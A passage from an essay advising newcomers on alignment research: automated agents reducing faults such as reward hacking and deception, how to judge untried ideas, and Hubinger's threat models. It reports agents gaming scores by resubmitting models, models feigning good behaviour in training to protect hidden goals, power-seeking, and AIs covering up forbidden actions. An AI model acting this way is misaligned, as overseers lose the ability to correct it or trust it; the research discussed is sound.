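| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 152 | 67% |
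| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain a needless advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 188 | 39% |
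| Sycophancy | Agrees with a user who is wrong | 221 | 26% |

The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size. They also beat the untrained model in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model improvises conversations to provoke another into misbehaving.

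The table's rows are not really comparable as a ranking from easy problems to hard ones, because the faults had different benchmarks and often different models. On sycophancy, the best method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, which implies that it closed less than 10% on the third. The low overall figure for sycophancy is therefore largely due to one benchmark.

### How quickly the gains ran out

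Chen and colleagues plotted the best score so far after every attempt. On average, it reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run. In a run of 160 methods, the first 40 would therefore produce about 80% of the improvement.

These returns diminish slightly faster than the logarithmic returns in Cotton-Barratt's model. If the score had started at zero with the first method and grown with the logarithm of the number tried, it would have reached 73% of its final value after 40 of the 160 methods.

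Any record of best scores flattens over time, even if good ideas are not running out. If each attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution, the 40th would have a 1 in 40 chance of setting a new record and the 160th a 1 in 160 chance. The agents' later methods tended to score higher than their earlier ones, so they did better than random draws. But we can't tell from the shape of the curve alone how much of the slowdown came from good ideas running out.

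Two longer runs show that an early plateau can be misleading. Twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger models, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The scores in the table combine the share of the gap closed with the number of behaviours improved.

| Model | After 2 hours | After 1 day | After 3 days | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4, 32 billion parameters | 11 | 17 | 18 | 22 |
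| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 4 | 20 | 39 | 39 |

Progress on the smaller model almost stopped after the first day and then picked up again. On the larger model, the last 80 hours and 112 submissions brought no improvement.

Even then, the agents could still raise the models' safety scores, but they had run out of ways to do so while keeping the models equally helpful, which is a harder problem. One submission for the smaller model scored 48, more than twice the winner's score, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. Every other submission that beat the winner failed the same check.

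Results also depended on which training methods the agents could use. In one test on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues limited the agents to ordinary training on example answers, and more than 150 attempts closed only 4.5% of the gap. The agents closed 19% when they could also train a model to match the probabilities that an unchanged copy of itself gives to each next word, and 26% when they could use any method. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern resembles molecular biology, where a topic could look exhausted until a new method arrived.

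The later gains in score may also have been worth less than the earlier ones. For two of the faults, Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from different places in the ranking. On prompt injection, a mid-ranked method reduced the harm rating from 8.7 to 2.5 on a ten-point scale, and the top-ranked one reduced it to 2.1. On deception, the mid-ranked method did about as well as the top-ranked one. If the other faults are similar, scores kept rising after the models' behavior had mostly stopped improving.

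### Better ideas, or more attempts?

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. All 28 had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to describe a training method, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and tested. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On jailbreaks, for example, the best AI method closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% on average over several runs, while six human ideas averaged 20%.

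The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for that long cost around $130. One researcher working for eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200. The $4 excludes graphics cards, which the first experiment's $22 an hour included, so agents did not necessarily become five times cheaper within a few months.

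The contest was very uneven because the human researchers had one attempt each and never saw a result, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and reported the best. That best score was probably somewhat lucky. The scoring was also harsh on first attempts, because an idea that improved two benchmarks but missed the third scored zero. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, though some of the researchers might have fixed the problem with another attempt. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

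Their other results suggest the main difference was the number of attempts. On deception, the best human idea and the best AI idea were both basically to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The expert had found the right approach but had no chance to refine it.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both sets ended with similar scores. This shows that the agents did not need the human ideas, but not whether those ideas were good, because the agents could abandon any that did not work.

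In a further test on jailbreaks, each of the five agents started from a different human idea. Their search was more varied for about 20 methods, but then they converged as usual and did no better than other teams. Different starting points had helped a lot in the first experiment. They probably helped less here because the literature on the ten faults already pointed to methods that work. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique. Researchers knew much less about which approach to weak-to-strong supervision would work, and the agents succeeded in several directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

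Many of the cheap gains on these ten faults were therefore improvements to known methods. People had probably not made them because trying 150 variations is tedious and, at human wages, expensive. An agent can do this kind of work for a few dollars an hour.

### How much of the gain is real?

Most of these results come from small models, but one test came closer to commercial practice. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 a version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours and 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap with only 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's released version had closed 72%.

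This result is more encouraging than the failed trial on Sonnet 4. However, the agent was working to improve its score on Petri, which was also used to measure the final result. In the main experiment, Petri was an independent check. The test also covered only ten faults, far fewer than a company's full alignment training has to address.

Gains on one benchmark can easily fail to carry over to similar ones. When Chen and colleagues let agents work on prompt injection with a single benchmark, the agents closed 71% of the gap on it. On two similar benchmarks that the agents had not used, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. The main experiment therefore used several benchmarks at once.

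The methods also had side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of more than ten percentage points. The winning methods made models worse at following precise instructions for all ten faults. For five of the faults, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points, which a company might not accept in a product.

Attempts to game the score seem to have been a smaller problem than in the first experiment. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and none of them was a winner. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

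The same agents do much worse when there is no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credit for each. One question, from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt. The agents handled all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

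On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The evidence is limited, because the graders knew an AI had written the papers and the test covered only two questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models, which may do better. Still, the model they tested had reduced all ten faults in Anthropic's experiment, so the lack of a clear score in their test probably explains much of the difference.

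### What is left for a human newcomer?

A newcomer who wants to find a better training method for a well-measured fault now has to compete with agents that can test dozens of methods a day. Other companies are automating similar work. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its agents can handle well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Many beginners' projects are tasks of this kind.

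But newcomers can also use the agents, because Anthropic has released the code for both experiments. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each would cost $960, not including graphics cards. A MATS fellow's weekly computing budget would cover the model fees for two such runs. Chen was an Anthropic Fellow while working on the second experiment, so building such a system can be a fellowship project, at least for someone with research experience.

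The agents can't start without a test, and Wen and colleagues expect that designing tests will replace thinking of ideas as the main bottleneck. Careful people without much training can do some of this work. For each benchmark they considered, Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 model answers to check that the labels were correct and that the model was misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the question. They also made sure that each benchmark differed from other benchmarks for the same fault and could run in about half an hour. Since methods developed on one benchmark often fail on others, a new, independent test for a fault is useful even if several already exist.

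Some faults have no benchmark because they are new or rare, and these need one even more. Building one takes more judgement, since someone has to decide what counts as the fault and how to provoke it. *Takes on Automating Alignment* gives an example of making a vague question measurable. Researchers could score methods for removing harmful training examples by how much misalignment falls per example removed. Newcomers may soon share this work with software, though. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that automatically turns a few transcripts of a new fault into a test.

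People also have to check what the agents produce. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect that in the early stages of automation, people will still choose the targets, judge whether agents are only improving a measurement, and combine the evidence into an overall view of a model's safety. Most of this work requires more experience than a newcomer has. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, argues that automated alignment research depends mainly on institutional capacity, not on the AI's intelligence. If so, good engineers and managers could contribute a lot without proposing new alignment methods.

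Some checks are simple enough for a first project. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains last through extensive further training on other tasks, which commercial models often undergo. A newcomer could apply one of the winning methods to a small open model, train the model further on ordinary tasks such as programming, and rerun the same benchmarks. An agent could do most of the work, and the result would be useful even if the gains disappeared.

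## If an idea looks obvious and nobody has tried it, is it promising or naive?

Suppose a newcomer to alignment thinks of an experiment that would be easy to run, searches for it and finds nothing. It may be that nobody has thought of it, or that many people have, and they either saw why it would fail or tried it without success and never wrote about it. Which explanation is more likely depends largely on how many capable people have considered the idea.

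### Counting the people who looked

Suppose that ideas of a certain kind work with probability p, and that each capable person who looks at a working idea has a probability d of finding that it works and publishing the result. If n people have looked independently and nobody has published a success, Bayes' rule gives

P(works) = p(1 − d)^n ÷ [p(1 − d)^n + 1 − p]

Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of working (p = 0.1), and each person who looks at a working idea has a 10% chance of showing that it works (d = 0.1). A low d is realistic because most people who look at an idea think about it for an hour and then return to their own work. If two people have looked without showing that the idea works, the chance that it does is still about 8%. If thirty have, the chance is about 0.5%. The other rows of the table keep d at 0.1 and vary p.

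| Share of such ideas that work | Nobody has looked | 2 have looked | 10 have looked | 30 have looked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 10% | 8% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 26% | 4% |

An idea with an 8% chance of working can be well worth testing. Suppose each test takes two days, and someone who properly tests a working idea has an even chance of recognising that it works. If two people have already looked at each idea, about one test in 24 succeeds, so a success takes roughly ten weeks of work. If thirty people have looked at each idea, a success takes more than three years.

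A newcomer can't see n, because thirty failed attempts that nobody wrote about produce the same empty search results as no attempts at all. Someone who assumes that two people have looked, when thirty have, overestimates the chance of success by a factor of almost 18. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish only what worked, not the promising ideas they tried hard to make work and couldn't. They suggest that a searchable record of every dead end, like the one their AI agents kept, would save other people from repeating the same failures. Without one, a newcomer has to guess n, and if two and thirty seem equally likely, the chance that the idea works is about 4.5%.

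Old attempts also become less relevant when the tools change. In the same experiments, methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed because the models were too small, and Wen and colleagues think these methods might work on more capable models. Suppose thirty people looked at an idea before a much better model came out, and two have looked since. If the earlier attempts failed only because of the old model's weaknesses, n goes back to two and the chance to 8%. If the new model has only an even chance of making a difference to the idea, the figure is about 4%, which is still nine times as high as before. Companies replace their models every few months, so many obvious ideas in alignment may be untried because they have only just become possible.

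### What most newcomers think of first

People with similar training tend to have similar ideas, so more people will have considered an obvious idea than a newcomer would expect. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022) after a summer training about a dozen people at MATS. He guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some way of using AI to align AI, such as training one system to interpret another's internal activity or to find problems in its plans. People who know less about the field's arguments suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they appear until none are left. More theoretical newcomers, including Wentworth when he started, reinvent methods for a machine to infer people's goals from their behaviour.

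Wentworth also guessed that most people take about five years to get from such an idea to plausibly useful work. These are one person's impressions, which Wentworth called tentative.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, quoted the 75% guess in a comment and disagreed with the word "bad". Hubinger thought these were reasonable directions, but said they were "entire research topics unto themselves", not ideas for solving alignment. A newcomer who proposes using AI to align AI has named a subject that could occupy hundreds of people, and still has to choose a specific problem within it.

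Later events support Hubinger. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are a version of the idea Wentworth heard most often. No model available in 2022 could have done their work, so here too better tools made old doubts less relevant. Wentworth could fairly reply that the agents have mostly improved scores on faults that were already easy to measure. Either way, newcomers in 2022 gained little from suggesting the right topic, because so many others had suggested it too.

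It therefore makes more sense to count the people who have considered a particular experiment than those who have thought of the topic. Thousands of people have probably thought of training an AI to find flaws in another AI's work. Far fewer have asked whether a small model trained to criticise code helps a programmer find planted security holes within ten minutes, and perhaps nobody has asked this about a model released last month.

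Some readers of Wentworth's post thought that experienced people reject ideas too quickly. Quintin Pope argued that it is very difficult to predict what will work without running experiments, and that people's reasons for dismissing ideas are often wrong. Wentworth answered that in such a young field nobody can prove an idea will fail, so most people should ignore unlikely ideas while one or two people look into them. Radford Neal added that the standard objection to an idea may be mistaken. A newcomer who reads the objection in a paper may notice the mistake, but one who hears it from a respected mentor is more likely to accept it.

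Pope's argument has become stronger since 2022, because an inexpensive experiment can now settle many of these disputes. It also implies that ten people who rejected an idea for the same untested reason provide little more evidence against it than one person would, as with the failed attempts on 3-SAT.

### Schneier's law

Newcomers can also misjudge an idea when they honestly try to find fault with it. Anyone, even a beginner, can invent a code that they can't break themselves. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier explains in *Schneier's Law* (2011) that people then take their failure as evidence that nobody else could break it. The writer Cory Doctorow named the principle after Schneier in 2004, but it is much older. In 1864 Charles Babbage complained that everyone with even a moderate knowledge of codes was convinced they could invent an unbreakable one.

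A comment below Schneier's post quotes the example of Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. At college in the early 1970s, before he wrote PGP, he devised a cipher that he believed no intelligence agency could break. Years later he found the same cipher in several introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in simple code-breaking.

The same kind of calculation shows why a beginner's approval is weak evidence that an idea is sound. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of being sound, and a beginner notices the flaw in only one unsound idea out of ten. If the beginner finds no flaw, the chance rises to 11%. If an expert who notices seven flaws out of ten finds none, it rises to 27%.

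Schneier's law applies most directly to alignment ideas that have to withstand an opponent. A method for catching a deceptive model must still work when a capable model looks for ways around it, and its inventor is unlikely to think of them all. A method for making a chatbot flatter people less has no such opponent, so passing a good set of tests is more reassuring. Even without an opponent, newcomers often defend a plan by saying a particular failure is unlikely. Wentworth thinks this misses the point, because the failure is usually one example of a much broader class, and a plan that fails whenever something unexpected happens will fail in practice.

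### When neglect is no surprise

An untried idea can be worth taking seriously because people sometimes neglect good ideas for reasons unrelated to their quality. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a book about this, *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). Its first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, compares a $20 bill on a quiet street with one that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station. The bill on the street is probably real, but the one in the station is probably fake or glued down, because otherwise one of the many people passing by would have picked it up.

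Yudkowsky's best example of a place where obvious opportunities have already been taken is the market for a large company's shares. Thousands of skilled people look for errors in the price, earn a great deal when they find one, soon learn whether they were right, and can act without a committee stopping them. Where these conditions are missing, mistakes can last. Yudkowsky argues that Japan's central bank created too little money for years, although outside economists had explained the error, because its governors gained nothing personally from a stronger economy and nobody else could set the policy. The bank then reversed course and the economy grew. One country's growth is weak evidence about the cause, and *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (Barnett, 2023) reports a mistake in Yudkowsky's book that Barnett thinks undermines one of its key points. However, the general argument about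 incentives does not depend on Japan.

Yudkowsky also argues in the chapter that the lack of academic work on alignment before 2015 did not mean there was nothing useful to do. Academics build careers on work that their colleagues value, and few colleagues valued alignment, so hardly anyone had looked for useful work there.

This defence is weaker in 2026, when MATS alone gets about 2,200 applications in a round. Some topics are now crowded, such as the well-measured faults that AI agents already work on. Work that is dull or brings little credit is less crowded. For example, few people build a reputation by checking whether other people's improvements survive further training.

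A neglected problem can still be out of a newcomer's reach. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky describes people who fail because they don't check for this, usually because they assume that doing better on what they care about is enough to succeed. In alignment, someone might invent a training method that makes a model safer but noticeably slower. If companies choose models mainly by speed and price, they won't adopt the method, so the field's neglect of such methods doesn't create an opportunity.

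A long comment below the book's final chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, makes a more basic objection. Yudkowsky explains why society might ignore a good idea, but a newcomer needs to know how likely an idea is to be good, given only that it looks good and society has ignored it. That also depends on how many good-looking ideas turn out to be good, which the book doesn't estimate. The table above shows how much this matters. If 1% of ideas in a quiet area work and 50% of those in a busy one do, an idea that thirty people have looked at in the busy area has a better chance (4%) than one that nobody has looked at in the quiet area (1%).

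The commenter gives an example from Yudkowsky, whose wife had severe winter depression that ordinary light boxes had not helped enough. Yudkowsky spent about $600 on 130 light bulbs for their home, and they worked. Yudkowsky also reports a failure, a recipe for a meal-replacement drink. The commenter asks how anyone could have known beforehand that the bulbs were worth $600. As a rough rule, an idea is worth testing when its chance of working, multiplied by the benefit, is greater than the cost. If the bulbs had an 8% chance of working, the benefit would have to be worth more than about $7,300. The rule favours ideas that are cheap to test, even when most of them fail.

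People could have used some ideas much earlier than they did. René Laennec invented the stethoscope in 1816 by rolling up some paper to listen to a patient's heart, though Europeans had had paper for centuries. Bernard Sadow put wheels on a suitcase in 1970, but other inventors had patented wheeled luggage decades earlier, and department stores at first turned Sadow's version down. An idea that seems never to have occurred to anyone may have been around for a long time without catching on. We also can't infer from these or other famous successes how common overlooked ideas are.

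### Ripe apples

Some ideas stay overlooked for centuries, but others occur to several people almost at once. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists normally make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 cases, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three. When several people reach a result at about the same time, the tools and earlier findings they needed have probably just become available.

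Derek de Solla Price, the historian who claimed that a small group writes half of a field's papers, compared this to picking apples. Imagine that 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. The share of apples that k people reach for is then close to

e^(−1) ÷ k!

About 368 apples get no hands, 368 get one, 184 get two and 61 get three. The last two numbers are close to Merton and Barber's 179 and 51. Two or more people have reached for a quarter of the apples, yet more than a third are untouched, so duplication does not mean that the tree is bare.

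If only one discovery in ten were a duplicate, the same calculation would imply that about four fifths of the ideas were still undiscovered. But nobody has counted duplicates in alignment, and the calculation assumes that researchers find ideas at random. In practice they pursue the ideas they can see, so the ones that remain are probably harder to notice or less valuable.

Three groups worked on inoculation prompting in the same few months, soon after the discovery of emergent misalignment had made the idea easier to think of. Merton would have called the idea ripe. Another team's work on an idea is evidence that the idea is good, but it also leaves less for a newcomer to add. A topic where two teams have just had the same idea may still be a good place to look, as long as the newcomer avoids the obvious next step.

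### Can experts tell promising ideas from naive ones?

Experienced researchers can't always predict which ideas will work, so asking them may not tell a newcomer whether an untried idea is promising. Wen and colleagues had mixed success at predicting this. Their agents made progress in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, mostly with ideas they describe as simple and intuitive. One method was simple enough that a newcomer could have thought of it in an afternoon. The stronger model first learned from the half of the examples that its weak teacher was most confident about, then from all of them at a slower rate. This did about three times as well as the best method the researchers had tuned themselves.

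Another idea was more complicated, combining a search for a "truth direction" inside the model with weighted sampling, random changes to the network's parameters and an average over 16 training runs. But the agents' results suggest that a good argument for an idea is a poor substitute for testing it. In early trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a long list of specific ideas before the agents started. The agents then did much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. Wen and colleagues wonder whether such problems need research taste at all, or just a wide enough range of attempts.

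Researchers can try every idea when a test takes hours and software scores the result, but they have to choose when each project takes two people four months. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much experienced researchers agree on such choices and whether AI models can predict them.

Baig and colleagues began with 93 project proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to these proposals, and after some editing and additions there were 45 questions. Claude then wrote 135 new proposals to answer them. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged the new proposals, with four of them scoring each proposal from 1 to 5 and saying how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

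Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But when a researcher was strongly confident after discussion, researchers from the other pair agreed with them 68% of the time.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons where one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time on the 92 pairs that remained. Because these are clear cases, the figure is little evidence of how well experts judge an average pair of ideas.

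AI models did worse than the researchers. Of the 19 that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 scored highest with 60%, but it scored only 48% with less reasoning effort. The other models scored close enough to 50% that chance could explain their results. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, luck can easily shift a score by ten points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers discussed the proposals with a colleague and each model worked alone.

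The models had difficulty partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised five leading models' scores by an average of 17 percentage points.

The larger limitation is that nobody carried out the projects. TASTE measures what researchers prefer, and researchers could agree and still be wrong. Baig and colleagues analysed 129 disagreements and found that the most common cause, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to other situations. Experiments could settle many of these disagreements. Another 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and ease, and 17% came from one person misreading the proposal.

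The researchers' preferences also raise doubts about whether experts are good at spotting low-hanging fruit. Baig and colleagues asked five AI models which proposal in each pair was newer and which a two-person team was more likely to finish. The researchers tended to prefer proposals that the models rated as newer and harder to finish. The models' ratings may be poor, but an expert who cares about novelty could easily undervalue an easy and slightly boring project.

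An informal trial from December 2025 suggests that proposals are hard to judge partly because reviewers have little time. Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in the fellowship's selection round without telling the selectors. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Baig and colleagues think this partly shows that models can write good proposals and partly that short reviews are unreliable.

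A newcomer can roughly estimate how much weight to give an expert's opinion. Suppose, generously, that experts are right as often as they agree with each other. One researcher's quick approval (53% agreement) would then raise an idea's chance of working from 8% to about 9%, and confident approval after a discussion (68% agreement) would raise it to about 16%. A quick rejection should be equally weak evidence against an idea. However, all the proposals in TASTE had already passed several rounds of filtering, so experts may be much better at recognising a really bad idea.

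### Checks to make before starting

An expert's memory of past attempts may be more useful than their opinion of the idea. Someone who has worked on a topic for two years often knows who tried an idea and gave up, which a search won't reveal. A newcomer can ask two or three such people what happened when others tried it. If a careful attempt had an even chance of succeeding with a workable idea, its failure halves the odds that the idea works, about as much as if six or seven people had only glanced at it and found nothing.

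It also helps to write down why nobody has done it yet. A good reason is specific and checkable, such as that the work needs a model that came out in the autumn, a skill few people in alignment have, or two weeks of tedious labelling. "Nobody else has thought of it" is a bad reason if most machine-learning graduates would have the idea in their first week.

If the idea is really a topic, the newcomer should shrink it until it fits into a few days and decide beforehand which result would count as failure. For the idea about criticising code, the test could plant security holes in ten programs and compare how many a few volunteers find with and without the model's comments. A test this small may be enough to show that the comments are useless, though it can't prove that the method works.

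Wentworth recommends that people whose ideas must withstand an opponent look for problems with their own plans, preferably in a group whose members attack each other's plans. Having a second and third idea ready makes it easier to give up the first. Wentworth prefers groups of peers to a single mentor because beginners are less likely to defer to each other. Brian Snow, a senior cryptographer at the US National Security Agency, reportedly told Zimmermann never to trust a code from someone who had not first spent a long time breaking other people's. A beginner in alignment could similarly try to defeat a few published methods before proposing a new one, and any success would itself be a useful result.

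Yudkowsky advises betting on everything where the answer will become known. A newcomer who writes down a probability before each test will gradually learn what share of their good-looking ideas work, which is the number missing from the calculation at the start. Learning that share precisely takes a while, because two successes in 20 tests suggest a rate of 10%, but the true rate could be from about 1% to 32%.

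When a test fails, the researcher can post a few paragraphs online about what they tried, which model they used and how it went wrong, so that the next person with the same idea can learn that someone has tried it at least once.

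## Are the easy alignment problems the ones that matter?

A small test can show a newcomer whether an idea works, but not whether it would make advanced AI any safer. John Wentworth, who thought newcomers start with the same few bad ideas, later criticized the whole field in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He argues that most researchers choose problems because they are easy, and that the problems most likely to decide whether people survive advanced AI get little attention. He compares these researchers to a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. Nate Soares of MIRI complained in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that almost nobody was working on the most central technical challenges.

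### How easy problems could take over a field

Wentworth explains the process with two imaginary researchers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy-related work. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. He gets small results on simplified versions and feels he is making progress, so he carries on. Funders can also see Bob's results, but can't easily tell whether they make advanced AI safer.

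The effect can be large even if everyone is sensible and honest. Suppose 100 people start on central problems and 100 on easy ones. If 60% of the first group and 10% of the second give up each year, after three years about 6 people work on the central problems and 73 on the easy ones. The central problems' share has fallen from half to 8%, although nobody preferred easy problems at the start. Newcomers then choose from projects that the 73 suggest.

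Wentworth thinks AI companies make this worse. A company head who wants to build advanced AI quickly will probably listen to safety researchers whose views allow it and ignore those who say it can't be done safely. People also tend to avoid problems they have no idea how to start on.

Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people who know about as much applied mathematics as a physics PhD graduate, because they are more likely to recognise a problem that a familiar tool might solve. In the comments, Wentworth adds that people can in principle learn most of this on their own if they stay motivated. One reader who seemed to fit the description was a physics PhD student whose only lead was to apply to MATS, which the student thought sounded like "a great way to end up doing streetlight research".

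### Replies to Wentworth

One commenter agreed that most work on current models focuses on what is easy to study rather than what matters, but thought Wentworth was wrong to dismiss the whole field. For years, many language researchers said neural networks only imitated the surface of language, but even the sceptics now mostly accept that the networks were a big step forward. Work can therefore help with a hard problem without seeming to address it directly.

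Wentworth answered that every field produces a lot of bad work, but that in alignment the most popular work is bad. The commenter replied that popularity had been a poor guide in AI too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed an early paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they get larger. Wentworth then made an exception for interpretability, which he thought might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

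Another reader thought the story about Alice and Bob was far too confident about both topics. Theorists have shown that ELK and debate could fail in the worst case, but a patchwork of imperfect methods might still work in practice. If such a patchwork exists, Alice may have stopped at the first obstacle.

Moving to theory doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, since a mathematician can also choose a theorem because it looks provable. A commenter pointed out that theorists lack regular feedback from experiments, so they can produce elegant mathematics that never helps anyone. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes a similar complaint about mathematical approaches, because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks.

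Wentworth's argument gives a good reason not to treat a steady flow of results as proof of value. But it does not show that easy work is worthless, or that Alice was wrong to leave. Suppose solving ELK would be worth 1,000 times as much as Bob's small result, and another year of Alice's work had a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving it. Bob's result would then be worth ten times as much as Alice's year. If the chance were 1 in 100, her year would be worth ten times as much as his result. Most of the disagreement is about that chance, which nobody knows.

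### The part that has not arrived yet

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, is more positive about existing work but also thinks the hardest problems are still ahead. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. Hubinger would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection over what a typical person would.

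Hubinger explains why this is not very reassuring with a graph by Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders. The graph shows how likely people think it is that alignment is trivial, as hard as building the steam engine, as hard as the Apollo programme, or as hard as solving P versus NP. If developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, Hubinger puts alignment at the steam engine level or below and expects them to succeed. But Hubinger has seen little evidence that rules out the Apollo level.

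This uncertainty affects how much easy improvements matter. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be at the steam-engine level, with a 2% risk of disaster, or at the Apollo level, with a 50% risk. Halving the risk in the easy case lowers the overall risk by half a percentage point. Cutting the risk in the hard case by a twentieth, to 47.5%, lowers the overall risk by 1.25 points. The comparison depends on companies handling the easy case well. If they are careless and the risk there is 20%, halving it lowers the overall risk by 5 points.

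Hubinger divides the hard part of alignment into two problems. First, people have to judge the work of systems more capable than they are. In 2025, people could still understand what models did by reading it, sometimes with help from another model. Second, a model has to behave well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well when nobody can check. In early 2024, Hubinger had listed three ways this could go catastrophically wrong.

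| Possible cause | Chance of catastrophe given in 2024 | What had happened by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text gives a model harmful goals | 5–10% | Looked unlikely, so Hubinger lowered it to 1–5% |
| Training with rewards brings out a misaligned personality | 10–15% | Had happened, in forms that were easy to detect |
| Training on long tasks in the real world rewards seeking power | 20–25% | Hardly tested, because companies did little such training |

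Hubinger worries most about the last row. A model that learns how to keep a business running for years has good reasons to gather money and influence. If it also develops goals of its own, it may behave well during training to protect them. Rewards based on results would then not correct those goals, because the model would already be doing what the developers reward.

A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* thought researchers already had useful evidence about the hard part, because today's models are evidence that intelligence need not look like the ruthless pursuit of a goal. On this view, training would have to apply very strong pressure to overcome the harmless habits models start with. This is a fair reason to lower the figure in the last row, but much longer tasks might provide that pressure.

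The second row has already become more worrying. Hubinger considered the early cases easy partly because the models stated their bad intentions in their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Researchers discovered these cases, so they are not the hard version either, but a newcomer's method that relies on reading a model's reasoning may soon stop working.

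Researchers can start on the hard part before it arrives by building model organisms, which are models they deliberately misalign in a known way. They can then test whether a method for detecting or correcting the fault works. Hubinger says this approach has already taught researchers a lot about misaligned personalities, including the importance of inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting came from cheap experiments, so an easy project can at least contribute to the easier version of a central problem. Hubinger wanted the next model organisms to cover training on long tasks.

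### The price of ambition

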